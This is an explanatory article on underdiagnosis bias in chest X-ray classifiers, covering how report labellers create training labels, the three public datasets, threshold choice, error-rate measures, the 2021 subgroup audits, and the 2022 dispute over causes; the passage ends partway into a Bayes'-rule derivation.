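# Underdiagnosis bias in chest X-ray classifiers

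## How a chest X-ray classifier declares a patient healthy, and how its errors are counted

A chest X-ray classifier has underdiagnosis bias if it labels ill patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. The classifier is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes a chest X-ray and returns a score for each of a list of findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Many classifiers also return a score for "no finding", the label for an X-ray with none of the listed diseases on record. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, December 2021) provided the best-known evidence of this bias. It reported that models wrongly gave the "no finding" label more often to ill patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes.

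The chest X-ray is the most common medical imaging examination in the world, but many places have hardly any radiologists to read it. In 2015, Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*). Even in well-staffed hospitals, an emergency physician often looks at the image first and a radiologist looks at it later. A program that could sort the ill from the healthy in the meantime would be useful if it worked about equally well for everyone.

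Arguments about underdiagnosis bias tend to mix up how well a model ranks patients, where the cut-off between "ill" and "healthy" lies, and whether the labels used to judge the model are correct. Each of these enters at a different point between the X-ray and the decision.

### From the X-ray to the training label

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reprint a report from a Boston hospital. The patient had a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and doctors wanted to know whether pneumonia was causing a new fever. Radiologists at that hospital have a short note on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and any earlier images, and they dictate their reports to speech-recognition software as they read the images. The radiologist found no consolidation (lung tissue filled with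 fluid or pus) but described bulky, abnormal contours in the middle of the chest, unchanged from before and consistent with the lymphoma. The report's closing summary, called the impression, was "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

To train a classifier, software first turns hundreds of thousands of such reports into yes-or-no labels. The most widely used report labeller, developed at Stanford and described in *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), is a set of hand-written rules. It searches the impression for phrases from a list compiled by radiologists, then classes each mention as negative, uncertain or positive. Some rules for uncertainty have to run before the rules for negation, because otherwise the word "exclude" would make "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) count as negative. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. The program then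 merges the mentions of each disease. One positive mention makes the disease positive, and if there is none, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. The labeller assigns "No finding" when no disease is positive or uncertain.

The software mislabelled the lymphoma patient's X-ray. It assigned the labels "pneumonia" and "lung cancer", taking the pneumonia label from sentences in which the radiologist ruled pneumonia out. A labeller that read only this impression, and read it correctly, would have made the opposite error. It would have marked the X-ray "no finding" because the impression only rules diseases out, even though the lymphoma was visible in the image.

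A "no finding" label does not quite mean that the patient is healthy. In a companion paper on the Boston data, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) include a report whose impression is "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process." It gets the label, although the radiologist excluded only acute disease. In a sample report from Stanford, old rib fractures count as a positive finding, which would deny the label to a patient with healthy lungs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also describe a looser version of the rule than Irvin and colleagues do, in which an image is "no finding" if no disease is positive, so a report of possible pneumonia could still get the label.

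The usual measure of a labeller's performance is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that receive the label). On 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand, the labeller scored 0.769 for "no finding", its lowest score on any of the 14 labels. On 687 Boston reports, its F1 score for "no finding" was 0.531, with a precision of 0.382 and a recall of 0.867. That precision probably understates the labeller's performance, because the sample was deliberately rich in disease and included only 30 reports that truly had no finding.

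Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) checked the labels more directly in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They took 1,200 Boston reports that the software had marked "no finding", roughly 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group, and a radiologist on the team read the text. The label was correct for 64.1% of them. For the study of bias, differences between groups matter more than this overall figure. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the sexes, the ethnic groups or their combinations, though with only about 200 reports per combination, the check could easily have missed a modest difference. Accuracy did differ by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those between 18 and 40.

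All of these checks compare the label with the report. Agreement between the label and the image is much worse. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer labeller on Stanford data. Averaged over the 14 labels, it reached an F1 of 0.93 on 339 reports that radiologists had labelled from the text. On 154 studies that radiologists had labelled from the images alone, it scored 0.34, and the best variant tested reached 0.44. The image set is small, but the labeller's errors can't explain a gap that large. Radiologists write for a colleague who knows the patient, and presumably leave out a good deal that a classifier would need.

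Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that the labels rest on neither expert annotation nor confirmed clinical outcomes. If doctors overlook disease more often in one group, the labels will contain the same bias, and testing a classifier against those labels cannot reveal it.

### The three public collections

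Most research on this bias uses three collections of X-rays, each from a single American hospital. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert share the Stanford labeller and its 14 labels. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, labelled ChestX-ray14 using their own text mining and a different list of diseases.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | Stanford Hospital, California | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, Maryland |
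| Years | 2011–2016 | 2002–2017 | 1992–2015 |
| Images | 377,110 | 224,316 | 112,120 (frontal only) |
| Patients | 65,379 | 65,240 | 30,805 |
| "No finding" | 33.0% of studies | 8.9% of studies | 53.9% of images |
| Sex and age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race and insurance | Yes, through linked hospital records | Race in use by 2022, insurance since 2024 | No |

The datasets cover very different patients. Those in MIMIC-CXR had all come through the emergency department at some point. CheXpert includes both inpatients and outpatients. The NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital that admits people because they have an illness its institutes are studying.

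The share of images labeled "no finding" ranges from 9% to 54%, and differences in how ill the patients were can explain only part of that range. The label also depends on which diseases are listed. Wang and colleagues first published their collection with eight diseases, and 84,312 images had none of them. When they extended the list to fourteen and updated the text mining, that number fell to 60,412, even though the collection had grown by about 3,000 images.

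Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compared racial groups and insurance types only in MIMIC-CXR. They explain that the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack this information. Of the rest, about 68% come from white patients, 19% from Black patients and 6% from Hispanic patients. About 9% come from patients on Medicaid, so the groups of most interest are small, and their combinations are even smaller. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) assigns each Boston patient the race and insurance recorded most often across their admissions, because these entries can change between visits.

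Zhang and colleagues were already comparing racial and ethnic groups in CheXpert in 2022. Chambon and colleagues released insurance data for the dataset in 2024, recording each patient's status as of February that year. For someone who had an X-ray at Stanford in 2005, the listed insurance is therefore from nearly two decades later and is a poor guide to their circumstances at the time.

### From the score to a place in the queue

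Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image-recognition network whose initial weights were learned from everyday photographs. They shrank each X-ray to 256 by 256 pixels and trained the network to match its scores to the labels as closely as possible. The network receives only the image, not the patient's sex, age, race or insurance. It produces a separate score for "No finding" rather than calculating it from the disease scores.

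A score is not yet a decision. Someone has to pick a threshold, above which the model's answer is "no finding" and below which it is "ill". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single threshold for all patients, a shared threshold, and chose the one with the highest F1. In terms of counts,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where TP is the number of patients whom the model correctly calls "no finding", FP the number of ill patients whom it also calls "no finding", and FN the number of healthy patients whom it calls ill. FP and FN have equal weight, so this rule treats a missed cancer as exactly as bad as a needless second look. Other researchers choose differently. Lotfinia and colleagues, whose models detect individual diseases, set each threshold so that the model catches 80% of the positive images in a validation set. Zhang and colleagues used nominal values for illustration, on the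 ground that a proper choice requires knowing what each kind of mistake costs in practice.

Thresholds chosen on one collection of X-rays also tend to work poorly on others. Rafferty and Rajan chose theirs by F1 on one collection and applied them unchanged to the others. In most pairings of collections, the models then flagged nearly everything, with very high sensitivity and very low specificity. F1 fell more often and by more than AUC, which measures ranking and needs no threshold.

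What happens after the threshold is applied depends on the hospital. Radiology departments often report images in order of arrival, according to *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026). Triage software reorders the list by apparent urgency, so an ill patient mistakenly labelled "no finding" would wait behind patients who appear more urgent. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider this error worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a patient given the wrong disease label still sees a clinician, who may notice the mistake.

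How much harm the wait does is an empirical question. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) reports the results of LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of AI prioritisation for X-rays requested by family doctors. Across 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days both with and without prioritisation. If the main delay comes after the X-ray is read, a better place in the reading queue helps the patient little, and a worse one may do little harm. That would not help a patient whom a hospital sent home based on the model's answer.

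### The measures of error

Let $Y=1$ if the label is "no finding" and $Y=0$ if at least one disease is on record. Let $S$ be the model's "no finding" score and $\tau$ the threshold, so that the model's answer is "no finding", written $\hat Y=1$, when $S\ge\tau$. For a group of patients $g$, the three error rates are

$$\text{underdiagnosis rate}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,\,g)$$

$$\text{overdiagnosis rate}=P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,\,g)$$

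$$\text{false discovery rate}=P(Y=0\mid \hat Y=1,\,g)$$

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy, and the overdiagnosis rate is the share of healthy patients whom it classifies as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured both because a model that was noisier for one group would tend to make more errors of both kinds in that group, whereas a model biased towards "healthy" would underdiagnose the group more and overdiagnose it less. The false discovery rate is the share of patients classified as healthy who are in fact ill. A doctor who receives a "healthy" result would want to know this rate, while an ill patient would care more about the underdiagnosis rate.

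The standard statistical names are a trap here. The underdiagnosis rate is the false-positive rate of the label "no finding", because "positive" refers to the label and not to the disease. **A false positive for "no finding" is a missed disease. A false positive for pneumonia is a false alarm.** Both usages are common in this literature. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report a high false-positive rate in a group, they mean that the model overlooks its illnesses, and when Lotfinia and colleagues report one, they mean that the model raises too many alarms. Specificity flips in the same way, and in Zhang and colleagues' results for "no finding" a low specificity means a high underdiagnosis rate. For models that detect a disease, the plainest term is sensitivity, the share of images with the disease that the model flags:

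$$\text{sensitivity}=P(\hat D=1\mid D=1,\,g)$$

with $D=1$ if the disease is present and $\hat D=1$ if the model flags it. Low sensitivity means missed disease.

None of these rates exists without a threshold. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without one. For "no finding" it is the probability that a randomly chosen healthy patient scores higher than a randomly chosen ill patient from the same group (ties count as half):

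$$\text{AUC}=P(S_{\text{healthy}}>S_{\text{ill}}\mid g)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change that group's AUC.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and what actually happens. Among patients with a "no finding" score of 0.7, 70% should have no finding:

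$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,g)=s$$

Zhang and colleagues measure departures from this with the expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. They recommend checking it group by group, because a threshold on the score corresponds to the same threshold on the true risk only if the score means the same thing in every group. (Some papers, Rafferty and Rajan's among them, also speak of "calibrating" thresholds, which just means choosing them.)

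### Two groups at a shared threshold

An invented example shows the difference between ranking patients and applying a threshold. Suppose that the "no finding" scores in group A are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for ill patients and 2 for healthy patients. (These are raw scores, which need not lie between 0 and 1.) In group B every score is 0.5 higher, so the means are 0.5 and 2.5. The distance between the means is the same, so the AUC is 0.92 in both groups. Suppose also that both groups share a threshold of 1.5, and that 10% of group A and 20% of group B are healthy.

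| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| False discovery rate | 46.5% | 43.0% |

The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, but it misses more than twice as large a share of ill patients in B as in A, and wrongly flags only about half as large a share of healthy ones. This difference does not appear in the AUC, and someone who saw only the underdiagnosis rates might conclude that the model could not read group B's X-rays.

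The false discovery rate points the other way and makes B look slightly better off. Take 1,000 patients from each group. In A, 900 are ill and the model clears 60 of them, along with 69 of the 100 healthy patients, so 60 of 129 all-clears are wrong. In B it clears 127 of the 800 ill and 168 of the 200 healthy, and 127 of 295 all-clears are wrong. More than twice as many ill people slip through in B, but they are diluted among a larger number of correct all-clears. Writing $u$ for the underdiagnosis rate, $o$ for the overdiagnosis rate and $\pi$ for the share of healthy patients,

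$$\text{false discovery rate}=\frac{u(1-\pi)}{u(1-\pi)+(1-o)\pi}$$

If only 10% of group B were healthy, as in A, its false discovery rate would be 62.9%. B's apparent advantage comes entirely from its larger share of healthy patients.

By the same formula, an imperfect model cannot have equal underdiagnosis, overdiagnosis and false discovery rates in two groups with different proportions of healthy patients, whatever thresholds are used. For example, raising the threshold for group B alone to 2.0 would give it the same underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis rates as A, with no retraining. But its false discovery rate would fall to 27.9%, against 46.5% in A, widening the gap on that measure from 3.5 points to almost 19.

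## 2020 to 2021: the first subgroup audits and the finding of underdiagnosis

In 2020, two teams compared the performance of chest X-ray classifiers across groups of patients instead of reporting one overall score. One team varied the proportion of men and women in the training data to see how a shortage of either affected performance. The other trained its models in the usual way and measured how much disease the models detected in each group. Most of the second team later wrote the 2021 study of underdiagnosis.

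### Changing the share of women in the training data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14, with women supplying 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images. They kept each split at 48,568 images and matched the number of cases of each disease between the male and female sets. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits, measured AUC separately in men and women, and then checked the results on CheXpert and with two other network designs.

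Models trained on one sex did worse on the other, in both collections and with all three designs. The loss set in well before either sex disappeared from the data. When a sex made up only 25% of the training images, average AUC for that sex was already significantly lower than with an even mix. Going beyond half gained nothing: a model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on women as a model trained on women alone, and the same was true for men. (The 20 splits share many images, so the significance tests make these differences look somewhat more certain than they are.)

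This result concerns ranking, and it comes from training sets far more imbalanced by sex than the real ones. Women account for 44% of the images in ChestX-ray14, 41% in CheXpert and 48% in MIMIC-CXR, all closer to an even mix than to the 25% at which performance fell. If ordinary models perform worse on women, a shortage of women in the data is probably not the main reason.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) later repeated the experiment in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, and their results support that reading. Some patients in ChestX-ray14 have as many as 184 images, so a few people can strongly affect both training and testing. The team therefore kept one image per patient, preferring one that showed disease, and again varied the share of women in the training data. For some diseases, this share strongly affected the results. But for pneumothorax in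 ChestX-ray14, the models did better on men even after training only on women, while in CheXpert they did better on women. When the team trained on one collection and tested on the other, a large gap appeared only if the test images came from ChestX-ray14, regardless of the training collection. This suggests that the cause is something in the ChestX-ray14 test data, such as its labels or its choice of patients, rather than a general difficulty with women's X-rays.

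### Sensitivity by sex, age, race and insurance

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, McDermott and colleagues (2020) trained a DenseNet-121 on each of the three public collections without altering the training data. They chose one threshold per disease by F1 and compared the models' sensitivity between groups. For sex, the gap is the difference between men and women. For age, race and insurance, they measured each group against the median group and took the distance between the best- and worst-served groups. The table gives that distance in percentage points, averaged over all the labels, and the label with the largest gap.

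| Attribute | Collection | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | ChestX-ray14 | 19.0 | Enlarged heart, 39.3 |
| Sex | CheXpert | 6.2 | Consolidation, 13.9 |
| Sex | MIMIC-CXR | 12.3 | "No finding", 36.9 |
| Age | ChestX-ray14 | 41.3 | Emphysema, 100 |
| Age | CheXpert | 27.0 | "No finding", 60.4 |
| Age | MIMIC-CXR | 27.9 | Edema, 54.4 |
| Race | MIMIC-CXR | 23.3 | Airspace opacity, 36.1 |
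| Insurance | MIMIC-CXR | 13.8 | Collapsed lung tissue, 26.5 |

(For insurance, an appendix to the same paper gives an average of 10.0 instead of 13.8.)

The gaps for age and race look worse than those for sex partly because the measure is the distance between the best and worst groups, which usually grows with the number of groups even if all the differences are due to chance. The data have two sexes, three types of insurance, five age bands and six racial groups. Chance differences also tend to be larger when groups are small. The 100-point gap for emphysema means that the model detected every case in one age band and none in another, which probably reflects a handful of patients.

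Two of the largest gaps in sensitivity are for the "no finding" label, at 37 points between men and women in MIMIC-CXR and 60 points between age bands in CheXpert. Sensitivity for this label is the share of healthy patients whom the model classifies as healthy, so these are gaps in overdiagnosis.

The direction of the gaps is less clear than their size. Women had the lower sensitivity for 10 of 13 diseases in MIMIC-CXR, but the split was close to even in ChestX-ray14 (8 of 14) and CheXpert (7 of 13). Black patients fell below the median for 8 of 13 diseases, which is also weak evidence because about half of the six racial groups must fall below the median for any disease. Medicaid patients fell below it for 9 of 13, which is harder to attribute to chance because at most one of the three insurance groups can be below the median for any disease.

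The team also tested whether a group did better on diseases for which it supplied more of the patients. If so, collecting more X-rays from the neglected groups might close the gaps. Most of the correlations were positive, but only 5 of 27 were statistically significant. In ChestX-ray14, women made up 45% of the patients for each of three diseases, yet their sensitivity was 15.5 points below men's for consolidation, 7.9 below for nodules and 4.7 above for pneumothorax. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that larger numbers alone would not guarantee fairness. The examples support that, but the count of 5 in 27 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each test had only about 14 data points, one per label, and a strict correction for the number of tests, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.75 to be significant. The tests could easily have missed a moderate effect of group size. A later version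 of *CheXclusion* adds a model trained on all three collections together, which had the smallest gaps.

### The design of the 2021 study

In the 2021 study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues looked at the "no finding" label instead of individual diseases and asked how often a model gives it to people who are ill. They trained one model on each of the three collections and another on all three combined. The combined set uses the eight labels that the collections share (seven diseases and "no finding") and has 707,626 images from 160,624 patients. The paper reports 129,819 patients because it counts only those in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, leaving out the 30,805 in ChestX-ray14.

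The researchers randomly split each collection into training, validation and test sets, with no patient in more than one set. The test sets had 36,421 images for MIMIC-CXR, 22,274 for CheXpert and 6,373 for ChestX-ray14. The researchers trained each model five times on the same split, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the images. All the published rates are averages over these five runs.

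The models ranked patients well overall by the usual measure, AUC, despite their failures in particular groups. Averaged over all labels, AUC was 0.834 in MIMIC-CXR, 0.805 in CheXpert, 0.835 in ChestX-ray14 and 0.859 in the combined set, at or near the best published results at the time. For "no finding", the *CheXclusion* models had reached 0.869 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.885 in CheXpert.

The error rates depended on the shared threshold, which was set to maximise F1, and on the decision to count uncertain labels as negative. A patient with only a possible pneumonia therefore counted as healthy. If the model flagged that patient, the study recorded an overdiagnosis, even though the radiologist had suspected pneumonia.

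The researchers trained on the MIMIC-CXR images without race and insurance data but left them out of the comparisons on those attributes. They also dropped any group with 15 or fewer members and left Medicare out of their main graphs. Medicare is the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, so comparing its patients with others would largely have meant comparing old people with young people. Age is also a concern in comparisons involving Medicaid, but in the other direction, because most adults on Medicaid are under 65.

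### Whom the models wrongly cleared

In MIMIC-CXR, the models underdiagnosed women more than men, patients under 20 more than any other age band, Black and Hispanic patients more than white patients, and Medicaid patients more than those with other insurance. The combined set and CheXpert also showed higher underdiagnosis rates for women and young patients. The difference between the sexes was small in CheXpert, where *Supplementary Materials for Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, which accompanied the preprint, describes the women's rate as "slightly higher".

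| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most underdiagnosed sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| Least overdiagnosed sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| Most underdiagnosed age | 0–20 | 20–40 | Over 80 | 0–20 |
| Least overdiagnosed age | 0–20 | 20–40 | 0–20 | 0–20 |

The models often underdiagnosed patients who belonged to two of the worse-served groups more than patients who belonged to only one. The highest underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid, and the models underdiagnosed Hispanic women more than white women. The smallest of these combined groups did not always have the highest rates.

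Patients under 20 have the highest underdiagnosis rate of any age group, but they are also one of the smallest groups. They account for 2.2% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, which would be about 800 images in the test set, and the rate is calculated only from those with a recorded disease.

The 2021 paper shows its subgroup rates in graphs. The first version of *CheXclusion*, from March 2020, has a table of underdiagnosis rates for MIMIC-CXR that gives an idea of the scale. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe the MIMIC-CXR models in the two studies as identical, and the test sets are the same size, but the rates may not match exactly.

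| | Share of images | Men | Women | Medicare | Medicaid | Other insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 65.0% | 17.8% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 18.2% | 18.8% |
| Black | 17.9% | 20.7% | 27.5% | 27.6% | 41.4% | 18.2% |
| Hispanic | 6.2% | 11.7% | 45.9% | 27.2% | 40.1% | 13.6% |
| Other | 3.7% | 20.6% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 31.6% | 19.6% |
| Asian | 3.1% | 16.9% | 26.9% | 11.4% | 35.3% | 23.0% |
| Native American | 0.3% | 19.0% | 13.5% | 9.9% | – | 40.9% |

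Given these figures, the summary "women, Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients" looks too simple. Hispanic men had the lowest rate of missed disease of any combination of race and sex, and Hispanic women had the highest, almost four times as high. White women had a lower rate than white men. Among white patients, the rate was the same for those on Medicaid and those with "other" insurance, but among Black patients it was more than twice as high for those on Medicaid.

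The *CheXclusion* team found more underdiagnosis in women when averaging over the racial groups. The unweighted average of the rates in the table is 23.9% for women and 17.8% for men, but it counts Native American women as much as white women, who are far more numerous. Weighting each racial group by its share of the images shrinks the gap from 6 points to about 1. The same method applied to the team's rates by sex and insurance gives a gap of 3 to 4 points. Both estimates are rough, because the right weights would be the numbers of ill men and ill women in each group. Still, the overall difference between the sexes in these models was probably a few points, with far larger differences inside some racial groups.

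The models were more likely to miss some diseases than others. Compared with ill patients in general, the patients they wrongly cleared were more likely to have a lung lesion (a spot or mass that can be cancer) and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that some diseases are harder to detect than others. It also means that two groups with different mixes of disease could have different underdiagnosis rates even if a model detected each disease equally well in both.

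### Results that point the other way

ChestX-ray14 does not fit the pattern. Models trained on it underdiagnosed men more than women, and patients over 80 more than any other age group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the result for the over-80s may be partly due to the small sample, since the test set had only 37 images from that group labeled "no finding". The sample is small, but the relevant count is of images without that label, because the underdiagnosis rate measures errors among ill patients. People over 80 account for about 1% of ChestX-ray14, or about 64 test images, which would leave fewer than 30 images of ill patients. With so few, a measured rate of 30% could reflect a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 50%.

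Small samples can't explain the reversal between men and women, because both groups are large. The researchers suggest the collection's frontal-only images, different labels and unusual patients as possible causes, but the study doesn't separate their effects. The reversal, like the pneumothorax results of Weng and colleagues, counts against the idea that disease is simply harder for the networks to detect in women.

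The false discovery rate, the share of a model's all-clears that were wrong, was however often lower in the groups with more underdiagnosis. When a model cleared a woman or a young person, it was right more often than when it cleared a man or an older person. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to the different shares of ill people in each group, which is also why group B's all-clears looked slightly more reliable than group A's in the earlier example.

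The researchers still preferred to judge the models by underdiagnosis because they had triage in mind. They also rejected the defence that a group with less disease will naturally have more of its ill members overlooked, arguing that a higher rate of missed disease disadvantages those members even if lower prevalence explains it. This is a moral argument that applies whatever the cause of the gap, but deciding how to address the gap requires knowing the cause.

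### Selective bias or noise

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured overdiagnosis to distinguish a bias towards predicting "healthy" from noise. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. This was true of the sexes in all four datasets, of age bands in every dataset except ChestX-ray14, and of intersectional groups. The researchers concluded that the results were consistent only with selective underdiagnosis, not with a higher rate of noise.

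This is a convincing argument against noise. If the models had merely been worse at reading the X-rays of young Black women, they should also have raised more false alarms about them, but they raised fewer. The argument doesn't explain why the scores lean towards "healthy", however. The invented groups A and B earlier had the same pattern, with equal AUCs, because every score in B was half a point higher. Anything that raises a group's scores will produce this pattern at a shared threshold, whether the cause is prejudice in the labels or younger patients with milder disease. In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues centred their objection on the make-up of the datasets.

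### What the confidence intervals cover

The 2021 paper gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, and most are narrow. They measure how much each rate varied across the five training runs. All five models were tested on the same patients, so the intervals do not include the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. The same is true of the intervals in *CheXclusion*.

The omission is serious for small groups. *CheXclusion* reports an underdiagnosis rate of 13.5% for Native American women, plus or minus 2.8 points. Native Americans account for 0.28% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, so the test set would have about 100 images of Native American patients. If half of those show women, and two thirds of the women are ill, the rate is based on about 35 images. A sample of that size would give an interval of about plus or minus 11 points, and a wider one if several images came from the same woman.

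Sampling error matters much less for the large groups. By the same calculation, the rate for Black women is based on around 2,200 images, which gives an uncertainty of about 2 points, perhaps a few more because of repeat images. The gap between Black and white women was almost 14 points, which chance in the choice of test patients cannot plausibly explain.

Later researchers who did allow for the sampling of patients found the gaps again. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, trained a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR with one frontal image per patient, and built a test set of 1,757 images with roughly equal numbers from five racial groups. They reproduced a significant racial gap in underdiagnosis but found no significant difference in AUC. The curves for Black and white patients were similar, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each, as it does for groups A and B. The AUC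 finding is less secure than the underdiagnosis finding because the test set had at most 35 healthy patients per racial group, enough to detect a large difference in AUC but not a moderate one.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used MIMIC-CXR to test a different kind of model, which had learned from images and reports without disease labels. They estimated confidence intervals by resampling the test data 1,000 times. The model again underdiagnosed women, younger adults and Black patients more often than other patients, and overdiagnosed them less often. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

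*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) provides a benchmark for the size of the gap in recent conventional models. In a model trained only on real X-rays, the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and race were 26.0 points apart in MIMIC-CXR (confidence interval 21.3 to 30.7) and 12.3 points apart in CheXpert (9.6 to 15.0). These figures probably overstate the true gaps a little, because the difference between best and worst can never be negative and chance alone will push it above zero. Even so, the pattern persisted four years after the first study.

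### Bias amplification and the call for checks

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that the bias came from the data. Doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups. The researchers cite chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, as an example, because doctors miss it more often in Black patients than in white patients. They argue that a model trained on labels with such misses can reproduce them, and may also miss disease that doctors did catch in other patients from the same groups. They call the second effect bias amplification.

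They do not explain how a network would get from one to the other, but there is a plausible route. Suppose that radiologists overlook faint disease more often in one group, and that the network can detect membership of that group from the image, as other researchers had recently shown for race. The simplest way for the network to match its training labels is then to raise the "no finding" score for the whole group. That would lift some ill patients over the threshold even though their own reports were correct.

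The study's results fit this account but do not test it. The study counted an underdiagnosis only when the report listed a disease that the model did not detect, so these errors are in addition to any disease the doctors missed. Showing that the doctors' misses caused these errors would require training the same network on labels free of those misses and seeing the gap shrink, but no such labels existed for these collections. The researchers also named the report labeller as another possible cause, because nobody had yet checked whether it worked equally well for all groups. Zhang and colleagues did so on a small scale the following year.

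Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attributed the bias to the data, so they expected other algorithms to show it too. But they warned that the results might not carry over to health systems with different insurance or different relations between racial groups. That caution seems right, since the pattern for sex and age did not carry over even to the third American hospital.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues called on regulators to check for differences in underdiagnosis before approving medical algorithms, especially those meant for triage, and on developers to measure these differences during development and again after deployment. A year earlier, Larrazabal and colleagues had complained that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on computer-aided diagnosis did not list sex among the variables for describing test patients. The researchers had trained all the models in these audits themselves,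 so the case for checking commercial products rested on their presumed similarity in methods and data, not on errors found in any product. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged that separate thresholds for each group could easily equalise underdiagnosis rates, but argued against them, partly because small intersectional groups have too few patients to set a threshold reliably.

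## 2022: the dispute over what the finding shows

On 20 December 2021, ten days after *Nature Medicine* published the underdiagnosis study, three researchers at Imperial College London submitted an objection to the journal. The journal printed it in June 2022, along with a second critical letter and a reply. In the preprint of their letter, *Investigating underdiagnosis of AI algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) doubt that these three collections of X-rays can show why the error rates differ, or even whether the models are biased. They do not dispute the published rates or claim that the models are fair.

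Part of the disagreement is over the word "bias". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defined it as any difference in performance between groups, so for them a gap in underdiagnosis is a bias whatever its cause. Bernhardt and colleagues want to separate a bias of the algorithm from one already in the data. But Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also made a claim about the cause, that the models were probably amplifying doctors' bias, and the letter is mainly about that claim.

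### Population, prevalence and annotation shift

Bernhardt and colleagues think that patient groups in these collections probably differ in at least three ways, apart from random errors in the labels.

Population shift is a difference between patient groups in size or in characteristics such as age. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022) reports that, of 127,118 CheXpert scans, 78% come from white patients, 15% from Asian patients and 7% from Black patients. The average age is 64 for white patients and 56 for Black patients.

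Prevalence shift is a difference in how common each disease is, and therefore also in how common "no finding" is. Bernhardt and colleagues counted the label among women in CheXpert:

| Share with "no finding" | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Women under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

Annotation shift is a difference in how doctors or software label the same image. If doctors overlook disease more often in one group of patients, some of that group's X-rays will be labeled "no finding" when similar X-rays from another group would be labeled as showing disease.

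More X-rays from the smaller groups would help with a shortage of numbers, and comparing patients of the same age would help with a difference in age. Prevalence shift is also correctable, because it leaves the relation between image and disease intact. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of healthy patients in group $g$. If disease looks the same in every group, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a patient with image $x$ has no finding:

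$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,g)}{P(Y=0\mid x,g)}=\frac{p(x\mid Y=1)}{p(x\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}$$

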